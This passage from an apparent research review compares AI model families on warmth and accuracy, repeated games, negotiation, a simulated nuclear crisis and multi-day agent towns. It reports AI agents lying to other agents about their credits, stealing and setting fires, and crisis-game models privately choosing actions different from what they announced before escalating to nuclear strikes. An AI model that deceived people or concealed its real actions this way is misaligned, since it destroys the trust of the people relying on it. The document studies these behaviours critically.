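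Their test could hardly have detected an increase in agreement with users, because the three models resisted the user's view in only 4% to 6% of cases before any retraining. The 11-point increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found is more informative on this point, because their models answered most questions correctly at the start.

The two studies also disagree about emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions for Llama and DeepSeek. The remarks changed the warm models' scores on the same three tests of factual accuracy by at most 5 points, about as much as they changed the original models' scores. Medical reasoning scores fell more, with the original Llama dropping from 43% to 29% on a set of open-ended medical problems, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering.

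Prompting experiments give the clearest indication of when warmth helps. Warmer prompts improved answers to counseling questions from both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 8B. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm with emotional messages and direct with factual ones produced its best trivia score and kept its mathematics score within about a point of the baseline. Llama's results were different enough that an average across the two models would describe neither well. Telling Llama to be warm in every reply halved its medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because such a detailed prompt also encouraged it to work through the problems.

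### Why the experiments do not rank families

Even if Ibrahim and colleagues are right about the five models they retrained, it doesn't follow that a family with a warmer default character makes more mistakes. Suppose a model's error rate is e = a + bw, where w is its warmth, b is the cost of each unit of warmth, and a covers everything else that affects accuracy. The retraining experiments estimate b by changing w within one model. Comparing two families gives

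e₁ − e₂ = (a₁ − a₂) + b(w₁ − w₂),

which also includes every other difference between them. If b is 7 points and the first family is one unit warmer, it will still make fewer mistakes whenever its other qualities are worth more than 7 points.

The value of b may also differ between families, because it depends on how a model became warm. Retraining a finished model on friendly rewrites changes its tone without rewarding it for staying accurate. A developer can instead train for warmth and accuracy together, then test the model and correct it before release. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that such methods might balance the two better. Prompting a model to sound like a close friend in every answer is also a poor substitute for a model that is warm only when the user needs it.

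Some current models may be both warm and reliable. In the tests of sustained pressure described earlier, GPT-6 Astra was among the models that resisted users most, and it rarely failed to acknowledge what they had shared. This doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared, since Astra might be even more accurate if it were colder. To find out whether warmer families are less reliable, researchers would need to measure default warmth and error rates on the same prompts, in several versions from each family, and compare versions of similar general ability. The prompts should include messages from upset users who are wrong about a fact, because Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest drops in reliability in those cases.

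## Do the families have distinct styles in repeated games and negotiation?

Researchers also have models play games with fixed payoffs to see what each model does when its interests partly conflict with another player's. Many use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. A player scores more points by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

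Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate, because each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match.

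Suppose a player meets each strategy in a six-round match and defects once, in round 3. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's move | C | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat's move | C | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Player's points against tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Grim trigger's move | C | C | C | D | D | D | |
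| Player's points against grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Six rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned 18 points. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in round 3 gains the player 2 points in that round and loses 3 in round 4, after which both sides cooperate again. Grim trigger never goes back to cooperating, so after the same defection the player loses 7 points overall, or 5 if the player also defects from round 5 on.

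A player who waits until round 6 to defect gets 20 points, because the game ends before either strategy can respond. If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it. But then nothing they do in round 5 can affect round 6, so they should defect in round 5 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round. It assumes that each player is sure the other will reason the same way.

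The argument fails if the players don't know when the match will end. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total, and one who always defects expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as many points when δ is 1/2 or more. Against tit-for-tat the threshold is 2/3, because a player can also gain by alternating between defection and cooperation.

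Early results pointed to differences within a family. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play matches of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They first checked that the models understood the game by asking them about the rules and the record of play. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and were especially forgiving of opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. An opponent that moves at random can't reward cooperation, so Llama 3 came closer to the prompt's goal of scoring as many points as possible.

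### Tournaments with different chances of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models consider how long a match is likely to last. They ran seven tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, up to a limit of 30 rounds. The prompt gave the model this chance, the payoffs and the moves so far, and told it to maximize its total score.

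In six of the tournaments, one OpenAI model and one Gemini model played each other and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each of the twelve players started with two copies in a population of 24. After every copy had played every other, the researchers gave more copies to players with higher scores, and repeated this over five phases. The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two of the ten strategies, one that tries to infer how its opponent plays and one that moves at random.

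| Models | Chance of ending each round | OpenAI cooperation rate | Gemini cooperation rate | Claude cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 80.9% | 63.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 80.2% | 47.3% | |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% | |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% | |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% | |
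| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 87.3% | 84.4% | |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.8% |

The OpenAI models cooperated in at least 80% of rounds in every tournament. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated almost as often when matches were likely to be long, but nearly stopped when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. This fits the calculation above, since δ is then only 0.25. GPT-4o mini cooperated more when matches were likely to be short.

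The models' written explanations give some idea of why. In a coded sample, Gemini mentioned the likely length of the match in about 95% of its explanations, and the OpenAI models in about 76% of theirs. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mentioned the length in 146 of the sampled explanations and cooperated after only one of them, in which it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning helps determine the choice. A single case can't establish that, but it is stronger evidence than an explanation that merely agrees with the move.

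Gemini ended that tournament with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini had lost all its places by the third phase. The outcome exaggerates the difference in how well they played, because they averaged 2.207 and 2.171 points per round. The researchers squared each player's relative score before assigning places and removed surplus places from whoever scored lowest, so a small shortfall could eliminate a player.

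Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models. After it cooperated and its opponent defected, it cooperated again 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Gemini finished with 6 of the 20 places, Claude with 5 and GPT-4o mini with 3. Claude and GPT-4o mini had almost identical overall cooperation rates, so the contrast between them comes from the few rounds after a defection. Some of those defections came from the random player, and forgiving that player gains nothing.

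Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models, but they ran each tournament only once, used small models, and included Claude in only one tournament. Their study is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini respond differently to a short horizon. It is weaker evidence about the Gemini and GPT families as a whole, and weakest about Claude.

### Reciprocity and the last round in 25 models

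Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested many more versions. The study covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, tests of trust and ten cooperation games. Four of the ten are variants of the prisoner's dilemma, and others involve paying into a common fund or sharing a limited resource. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters in the prompts and told the models how many rounds they would play, usually ten.

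Sixteen models, mostly from cheaper tiers, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The other nine, which were larger models including four Claude versions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination.

Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated, and how often after its opponent had defected. The table combines these figures with cooperation in the last two rounds.

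| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4% | 4.1% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
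| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The Claude models in the table played much like tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent did. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

Affonso calls the Claude models "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", and compares the latter to grim trigger. For the larger models, the difference in forgiveness rests on very few cases. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 cooperated after fewer than 3% of defections, so it also meets the stated definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The evidence is much firmer for two smaller models tested under the same design. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after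 0.3% of 1,875 defections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 after 5.1% of 2,370.

Even a model that never cooperates right after a defection isn't necessarily playing grim trigger, since tit-for-tat never does either. The two strategies differ only when an opponent that has defected starts cooperating again. Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate of cooperation after an opponent cooperates might come from continuing to defect at that point, but some of it comes from the last round. A model that reciprocated all cooperation through round nine and always defected in round ten would score about 89%, because the last round is one of the nine in which a model can respond to an opponent's previous move.

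The models differ more clearly in the last round. In the experiments that Affonso cites, people cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56% to 59%, and Gemini 3 Pro in none. Since Opus 4.6 seldom cooperates with an opponent that has just defected, it probably kept cooperating with most opponents that were still cooperating. Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception among the larger Claude models, since its rate fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. Like Gemini's, GPT-4.1's rate dropped suddenly, from 47.1% to 1.5%.

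Affonso suggests that these Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, and notes that their explanations mention fairness even in the last round. The study can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. Cooperating at the end also gives up only 2 points against an opponent that is still cooperating.

Affonso describes Gemini 3 Pro as a "strategic exploiter" that builds trust and then takes advantage of it. A simpler description is that it plays well against the opponents it faced. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger in a ten-round match, the best play is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Defecting in round 9 as well would earn 30. Gemini 3 Pro takes only the first step of backward induction, defecting in the last round, and taking further steps would lower its score against these strategies.

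### Similar play in competitive games

The models differed much less in the other kinds of games. Affonso's competition score, based on three auctions and a game of dividing forces between battlefields, ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and strategic depth from 0.54 to 0.90, with no consistent difference between developers in either. Affonso suggests that models learn this kind of reasoning from similar pretraining text, while each developer's later training shapes how much they cooperate.

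The explanation is plausible, but the measures may make the models look more alike than they are. Coordination requires two players to make matching choices, so each model's score also depends on its opponents. One of the five games in the strategic-depth group seems to have faulty rules. Two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars, and both receive their requests if the total is 20 or less, but the lowest possible total is 22. The study gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but under the rule for totals above 20, each player does better by asking for slightly less than the other, down to 11.

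### Testing the 48-fold gap

The study's headline result is a 48-fold difference in cooperation, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This ratio reflects how close the lower figure is to zero more than how far apart the families are. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated in 3% of rounds, the ratio would have halved to about 24, but the difference in percentage points would have fallen only from 70 to 68.5.

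It also compares one of the largest Claude models with one of the smallest GPT models. GPT-5.4, which is in the same group of larger models as Opus 4.6, cooperated 48.4% of the time. Comparing those two models reduces the gap to 23 points, or a ratio of about 1.5.

The two models in the headline also faced different opponents. Opponents had cooperated in about 72% of the rounds to which Opus 4.6 responded and in only 31% of those to which GPT-5 Nano responded. A rough adjustment is possible because the study reports how each model responded to both kinds of move. If c is the share of rounds in which the opponent has just cooperated, a model's expected cooperation rate after the first round is

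c × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − c) × (rate after defection).

With c = 0.31, this gives Opus 4.6 a cooperation rate of about 32%. Including the first round, in which it always cooperated, raises the rate to about 38% and shrinks the gap with GPT-5 Nano from 70 points to about 37. This probably overcorrects, because some of GPT-5 Nano's opponents defected in response to its defections. The true gap under equal conditions is likely between 37 and 70 points.

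Comparing the nine larger models is fairer because they all faced the same fixed strategies. The four Claude versions cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5% of rounds, and the five GPT and Gemini versions in 23.0% to 56.2%. Each rate comes from only 56 to 90 cooperation games, but the 95% intervals for Opus 4.6 (63.8% to 79.3%) and GPT-5.4 (39.8% to 57.0%) do not overlap. This is reasonable evidence that the larger Claude models of that generation cooperated more than the larger GPT and Gemini models.

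The evidence for a lasting family trait is weaker. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation but reports no formal test, citing too few models per developer. Based on the rates listed in the study, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance among the 25 models, compared with an average of 25% if the same models were randomly assigned to seven developers of the same sizes. Most of the variance lies within families, partly because cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models and rose across Gemini versions.

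Affonso's trial counts are inconsistent. The paper reports 54,560 trials for the sixteen cheaper models and about 3,300 for the nine larger ones, which sum to about 57,860, but it gives the total as 51,906. The counts for individual models do sum to 51,906, with 47,969 for the cheaper models and 3,937 for the larger ones. The larger total may be the number of planned trials. The discrepancy matters little for the results above, which use the counts for individual models.

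### How the two studies fit together

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, OpenAI's models cooperated steadily and Gemini defected more readily. In Affonso's results, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in more than half of rounds.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear in both studies and help to explain the reversal. GPT-4o mini cooperated more in both, at 50.3% against 28.5% in Affonso's games and 87.1% against 76.8% in the tournament with a 25% chance of ending. It was also more forgiving in both. The contrast between OpenAI and Google therefore seems to have reversed because the newer versions behave differently, not because the studies measured different things. The difference in method did affect how often the models cooperated, however, and both of these rates were much higher in the tournament.

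Claude has changed too, though no Claude version appears in both studies. Claude 3 Haiku forgave most defections in its one tournament, while the six newer Claude models forgave between 3.7% and 8.8%. Affonso's measure also counts rounds after both players defected, but Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 39.7% of those rounds, so the broader measure doesn't explain the difference.

### Bargaining in words

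In a negotiation, models make offers, give reasons and decide when to concede, whereas the prisoner's dilemma allows only two moves and no conversation. The negotiators divide the surplus, which is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If the buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, the surplus is 40, and a price of 80 splits it evenly.

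*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in supply-chain negotiations where each side had private information. All 480 negotiations between each pair ended in a deal. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini took 54.3% of the surplus as the buyer and 57.0% as the seller. In the example above, GPT-5.2 would sell to Gemini for about 78 and buy from it for about 83.

This advantage depends as much on the partner as on the model. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 received 37.9% of the surplus when it negotiated with a copy of itself and 43.0% when it negotiated with Gemini. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models other than GPT-4o mini generally made more deals with models from their own series than with others. This tendency was strongest in Gemini models.

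Models also differ in how they open and concede. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 opened as a seller at about three times its cost, while every other model opened at about twice its cost. Two Gemini models behaved quite differently from each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, finished after an average of 5.7 rounds and got only 24.3% of the surplus in that role. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 7.1 rounds, conceded slowly as a seller and got 72.6% of the surplus, but it also completed the smallest share of deals as a seller (91.7%).

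*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found strong results for sellers with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It varied the surplus from 10 to 90 and found that sellers earned more than buyers when the surplus was small. Buyers earned more once the surplus passed about 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's style in the prisoner's dilemma does not seem to carry over to bargaining. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless because it seldom forgave and was willing to exploit cooperative opponents. If ruthlessness were a general trait of this model, it should have conceded less in bargaining, but the same version was the quickest to concede as a buyer.

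Affonso also concludes that cooperation and bargaining are separate, because models that cooperate 70% of the time don't demand a smaller share of the amount at stake. The evidence is incomplete because it comes from games between models, and only the sixteen cheaper models played each other. None of them cooperated more than 56.8% of the time. The same study reports that Claude models demanded 32% to 41% in a simple demand game while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some connection between cooperation and bargaining.

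### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one, which could be different. Their options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that leader.

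The models played 21 games in total, six between each pair and one by each model against itself. Some scenarios were open-ended, and others had a deadline when the side that was behind would lose. The table gives wins and losses against the other models.

| Model | Open-ended | With a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

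Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk". At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once it used or signaled nuclear force, it usually went further than it had announced. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games but never chose all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all. In games with a deadline, its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike on the last possible turn, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini was the least predictable. It did what it had announced only about half the time, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

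The contrast between open-ended and deadline games is large, but it is based on very few games. GPT-5.2 went 0–4 in open-ended games, with three against Claude and one against Gemini, and 6–2 in deadline games, with three against Claude and five against Gemini, so the mix of opponents changed along with the deadline. Even if every game were independent, an exact test gives a probability of about 0.06 that a shift as large as GPT-5.2's would arise by chance, and the same for Claude's. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios differed from the others in content, so the deadline may not explain the whole shift.

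Payne sees striking parallels with the earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments. GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games resembles the trusting play of the OpenAI models in that study, and opponents exploited it in a similar way. But the other comparisons show differences. Claude was the most forgiving of the three models in the tournaments but hawkish in the crisis games. In the tournaments, Gemini changed its play as the horizon shortened while OpenAI's model kept cooperating, but in the crisis games GPT-5.2 reacted most to a deadline. These differences could come from changes between model versions, since none of the three versions in the crisis games had played in the tournaments.

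Gemini 3 Flash allows a cleaner comparison, because the same version played both Affonso's games and the nuclear crisis. In Affonso's games, it was among the easiest models to predict. It returned cooperation 83.6% of the time and almost never cooperated after a defection. In the nuclear crisis, its opponents rated its announcements "not credible" 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude and 9% for GPT-5.2.

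The crisis instructions may have encouraged this. Payne told the models that the leader of one of the two states was unpredictable, and Gemini often described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Claude reasoned the same way when it played that leader against a copy of itself. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also played that leader in some games and never treated unpredictability as a strategy. Gemini did so in 29% of its turns and Claude in 14%.

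## How do the families differ when they run for days as autonomous agents?

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act repeatedly, for example by moving a simulated body, posting on a website or running programs. It can run for days and take thousands of actions, so rare behavior is more likely to appear than in a short test. If a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of its actions, a test of 20 actions will catch it about 2% of the time, and a run of 2,000 actions will catch it about 86% of the time.

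Small tendencies can also compound, because the harness stores what happened and later shows it to the model. An agent that insults a neighbor on Monday may read on Tuesday that the two are on bad terms, and act on that. After a week, its behavior depends on its history, its harness and the other agents as well as on the model.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks: two on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Google's open model Gemma 4. The agent software's standard instructions described a personal assistant with no goals of its own. When the researchers replaced this text with a description of the agents as artificial life, the share of the agents' messages that were unprompted rose steeply. Other changes came at around the same time, so the new wording may not account for the whole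 rise.

Each agent's style depended partly on whether it was interacting with the others. When the six agents talked to one another, their messages were so similar in content that a standard measure of separation between authors stayed near zero. The measure was well above zero for the work they did alone. The two Claude agents also diverged, with one writing essays and the other composing more than a thousand pieces of music. In a study with only one agent per model, researchers could easily mistake the effects of that agent's history for the model's character.

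### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of families over a long run in *Emergence World*. They built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and real weather and news, and ran five copies of it in parallel for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four worlds each used one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Every world had the same names, roles, rules and starting resources.

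An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. It recharges by going home and spending credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also beg, trade or steal. At the town hall they can propose new laws, tools or residents, or the removal of a resident, and a proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it.

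The instructions forbid crime but also give agents reasons to commit it. They list punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", then add that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool calls it an extreme crime, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One of the ten roles, the conflict mediator, is supposed to create conflict, including by physical confrontation. One model may therefore treat the town as a story and commit crimes that suit its character, while another takes the prohibition literally.

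| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes as a share of actions | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 332 votes, 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate number, 55–85% in favor | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | About 1.4% | Most active, near 55% in favor | 15 |

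The crime rate for the mixed world is estimated from the counts and rates that Akkil and colleagues give for its agents, who committed 237 crimes in all. In the Gemini world, crimes accumulated steadily throughout the 15 days. Its agents also built elaborate shared stories with no basis in the simulation's state, which the researchers call "shared hallucination".

The Claude agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end, they had cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and about seven of those votes were against. Akkil and colleagues call this world a stable deliberative government, but on their own scale, approval above 85% means that proposals pass with little real opposition. Some dissent may have gone unrecorded, because the proposer counted as one vote in favor and a proposal passed automatically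 after six more, so up to three agents might never have voted on it. Even so, this is very little dissent, especially from agents instructed not to vote for everything.

### An honest town and a lawful one

The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every logged action for possible deception, then compared its flags with records of credits, votes and events. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world, 12 in the mixed world, 5 in the Gemini world, 4 in the Grok world and none in the GPT-5-mini world. In a typical case, an agent told others it had no credits left and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed it still had credits.

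These totals need adjusting before they can be used to compare honesty. The Claude agents lived for 15 days and the Grok agents for about four, so the rate per agent per day was roughly the same in both worlds, at 0.12 and 0.10. One claim sent to five neighbors also counted as five lies, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The other 11 flags were for false claims that the agents had spread as declared experiments. The Gemini judge may also have missed lies by Gemini agents.

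Claude agents lied more than Gemini agents when each family ran in its own world, but the order reversed in the mixed world, where Gemini agents told 10 of the 12 confirmed lies and Claude agents told none. Akkil and colleagues conclude that deception depends on the model, as crime does. That holds within the mixed world but not across worlds, where the ranking changes. There were too few episodes of deception to be confident in either ranking.

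### Why two worlds died out

Violence alone doesn't seem to explain the collapse of the Grok world. Its first fight broke out within hours, and two agents were soon threatening each other over stolen credits, but the Gemini world had slightly more crime per action and no deaths. Agents die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill directly. Theft can take the credits an agent needs to recharge, and a fire closes a building for four hours, but Gemini agents faced both and survived.

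One of the confirmed lies in the Grok world may have come from confusion rather than an intent to deceive. An agent with about 15 credits kept announcing that its energy was at zero and asking for one more credit, but it never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but an agent that wanted more credits would still have had reason to use the ones it had. It may not have connected its credits with its need for energy. The Grok agents ran on a version with reasoning switched off, which could have made this kind of failure more likely.

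The GPT-5-mini world is a clearer case of limited capability. The agents submitted proposals but never voted on any, so they must have died from lack of energy. Only 23.5% of the buildings had visits from at least three agents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude world, and only 21.4% of the ordinary tools had at least three users. A reluctance to govern or explore could be part of a model's character, but letting its energy run out despite a warning in capital letters that it would die is more likely a failure to plan.

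The low crime count in that world is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. Agents that do little commit few crimes, and the rate of 0.4% per action was still higher than Claude's. Researchers could separate character from capability by recharging every agent automatically. If GPT-5-mini agents still ignored votes and stayed in a few buildings, their passivity would look more like a trait. It would also help to check that the agents understand the rules, as Fontana and colleagues did before their prisoner's dilemma matches, and to test a larger GPT model.

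### The same models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues use the mixed world to argue that an agent's behavior depends partly on the other agents around it, an effect they call "normative drift". The table shows how often each model's agents committed crimes in the two settings.

| Model | Crime rate among its own kind | Crime rate in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
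| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Claude's increase comes from a single episode. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned the library and twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from her twice. These were the only offenses by a Claude agent in 8,168 actions. Kade had committed none in the all-Claude world, where nobody had burned Kade's home. A fixed tendency to retaliate could explain Kade's behavior in both worlds, so the episode need not reflect a drift in norms. Larger Claude models behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly cooperating but defecting against players who defected.

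The tenfold fall in Grok's crime rate is harder to dismiss, but it may partly reflect which roles Grok played. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok world, but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed world. There, Gemini played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, two of the three characters in the fights that opened the Grok world. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime follows the model more than the role. They point to Kade, the risk researcher, whose crime rate was 0.07% when played by Claude and 3.6% when played by Grok. This comparison shows that the model matters in one role, but not how often Grok committed crimes in its three mixed-world roles when surrounded by other Grok agents.

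They also suggest that law-abiding neighbors restrained Grok. If so, those neighbors had little effect on Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, who committed 114 and 102 crimes, together 91% of the total. A simpler explanation may be that Grok agents mostly fight when provoked, and had fewer Grok neighbors to provoke them. This would still be an effect of the surrounding population, as in Claude's case, but the Grok agents would not have learned new norms.

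The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three crimes, even though it was the conflict mediator. Its crime rate was 0.6%, compared with 7.8% for Flora. Agents running the same model in the same world can therefore differ by a factor of 13, more than the difference between Grok's two rates. Crime in the mixed world leveled off near the end, which the researchers suggest may reflect saturation or growing restraint. The deaths of seven of the ten agents during the run could also explain it.

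A better test would run several mixed worlds and rotate the models so that each played every role among different neighbors. To look for normative drift, researchers could move an agent from a violent town to a peaceful one. An agent that had absorbed the first town's norms should keep committing more crimes than one that had always lived in the peaceful town, while an agent that had only been retaliating should stop.

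### What one run per world can support

The figures come from one representative run of each world. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and say that the general outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied. This makes the broad contrasts, such as survival in the Claude world and collapse in the Grok world, more credible, but they do not say how many runs they made or how much the numbers varied.

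The ten agents in a world can't substitute for repeated runs, because they affect one another. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the ten survivors in the Claude world count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent observations under the formula given earlier for panels of judges.

Akkil and colleagues describe the models as matched on cost, but they also come from different tiers. Claude Sonnet is the middle tier of its family, while Gemini Flash and GPT-5-mini are smaller, cheaper models in theirs. Claude's higher tier should help it most in tasks that need planning, such as managing energy. It is less clear that greater capability would reduce crime, since Gemini agents were capable enough to survive and still set fires throughout.

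All the researchers work at Emergence AI, which developed the platform, and they labeled each world themselves, with labels ranging from "stability" to "dysfunction". Some of their figures conflict. They report 28 arsons for Flora in one place and 56 in another, and they say the Grok world collapsed within four days, though the daily log shows its agents still acting on a sixth date. But they published the prompts and logs, so others can check the counts, and they state that the study doesn't rank models. The study gives good evidence that these four models, in this harness, led to very different societies, but much less evidence about the families.

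### Thirty hours on an island

Another way to look for default character is to give an agent no goal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put each agent alone for 30 hours on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents used Claude Opus 4.7, five used GPT-5.5 and five used Kimi K2.6. Every hour, the researchers put the objects back in their places and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept any notes it had written in its files.

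The agents had no assigned task, but a personality file described each one as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and they received an automatic message to continue whenever they stopped. The Claude agents built towers, drew patterns with the cubes, ran experiments on the island's physics and invented sports. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and the rock as a bowling ball. When it lost the ring in the ocean, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial.

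Thirteen agents that ran the same model from the same starting point developed quite different habits. Agent 12 made a new picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours and never climbed onto a raised platform, while eight others reached the island's highest point. The agents' notes help explain how such differences last. Every agent except agent 12 had written down how to get onto platforms by combining a jump with a movement. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it kept trying to build towers by throwing them.

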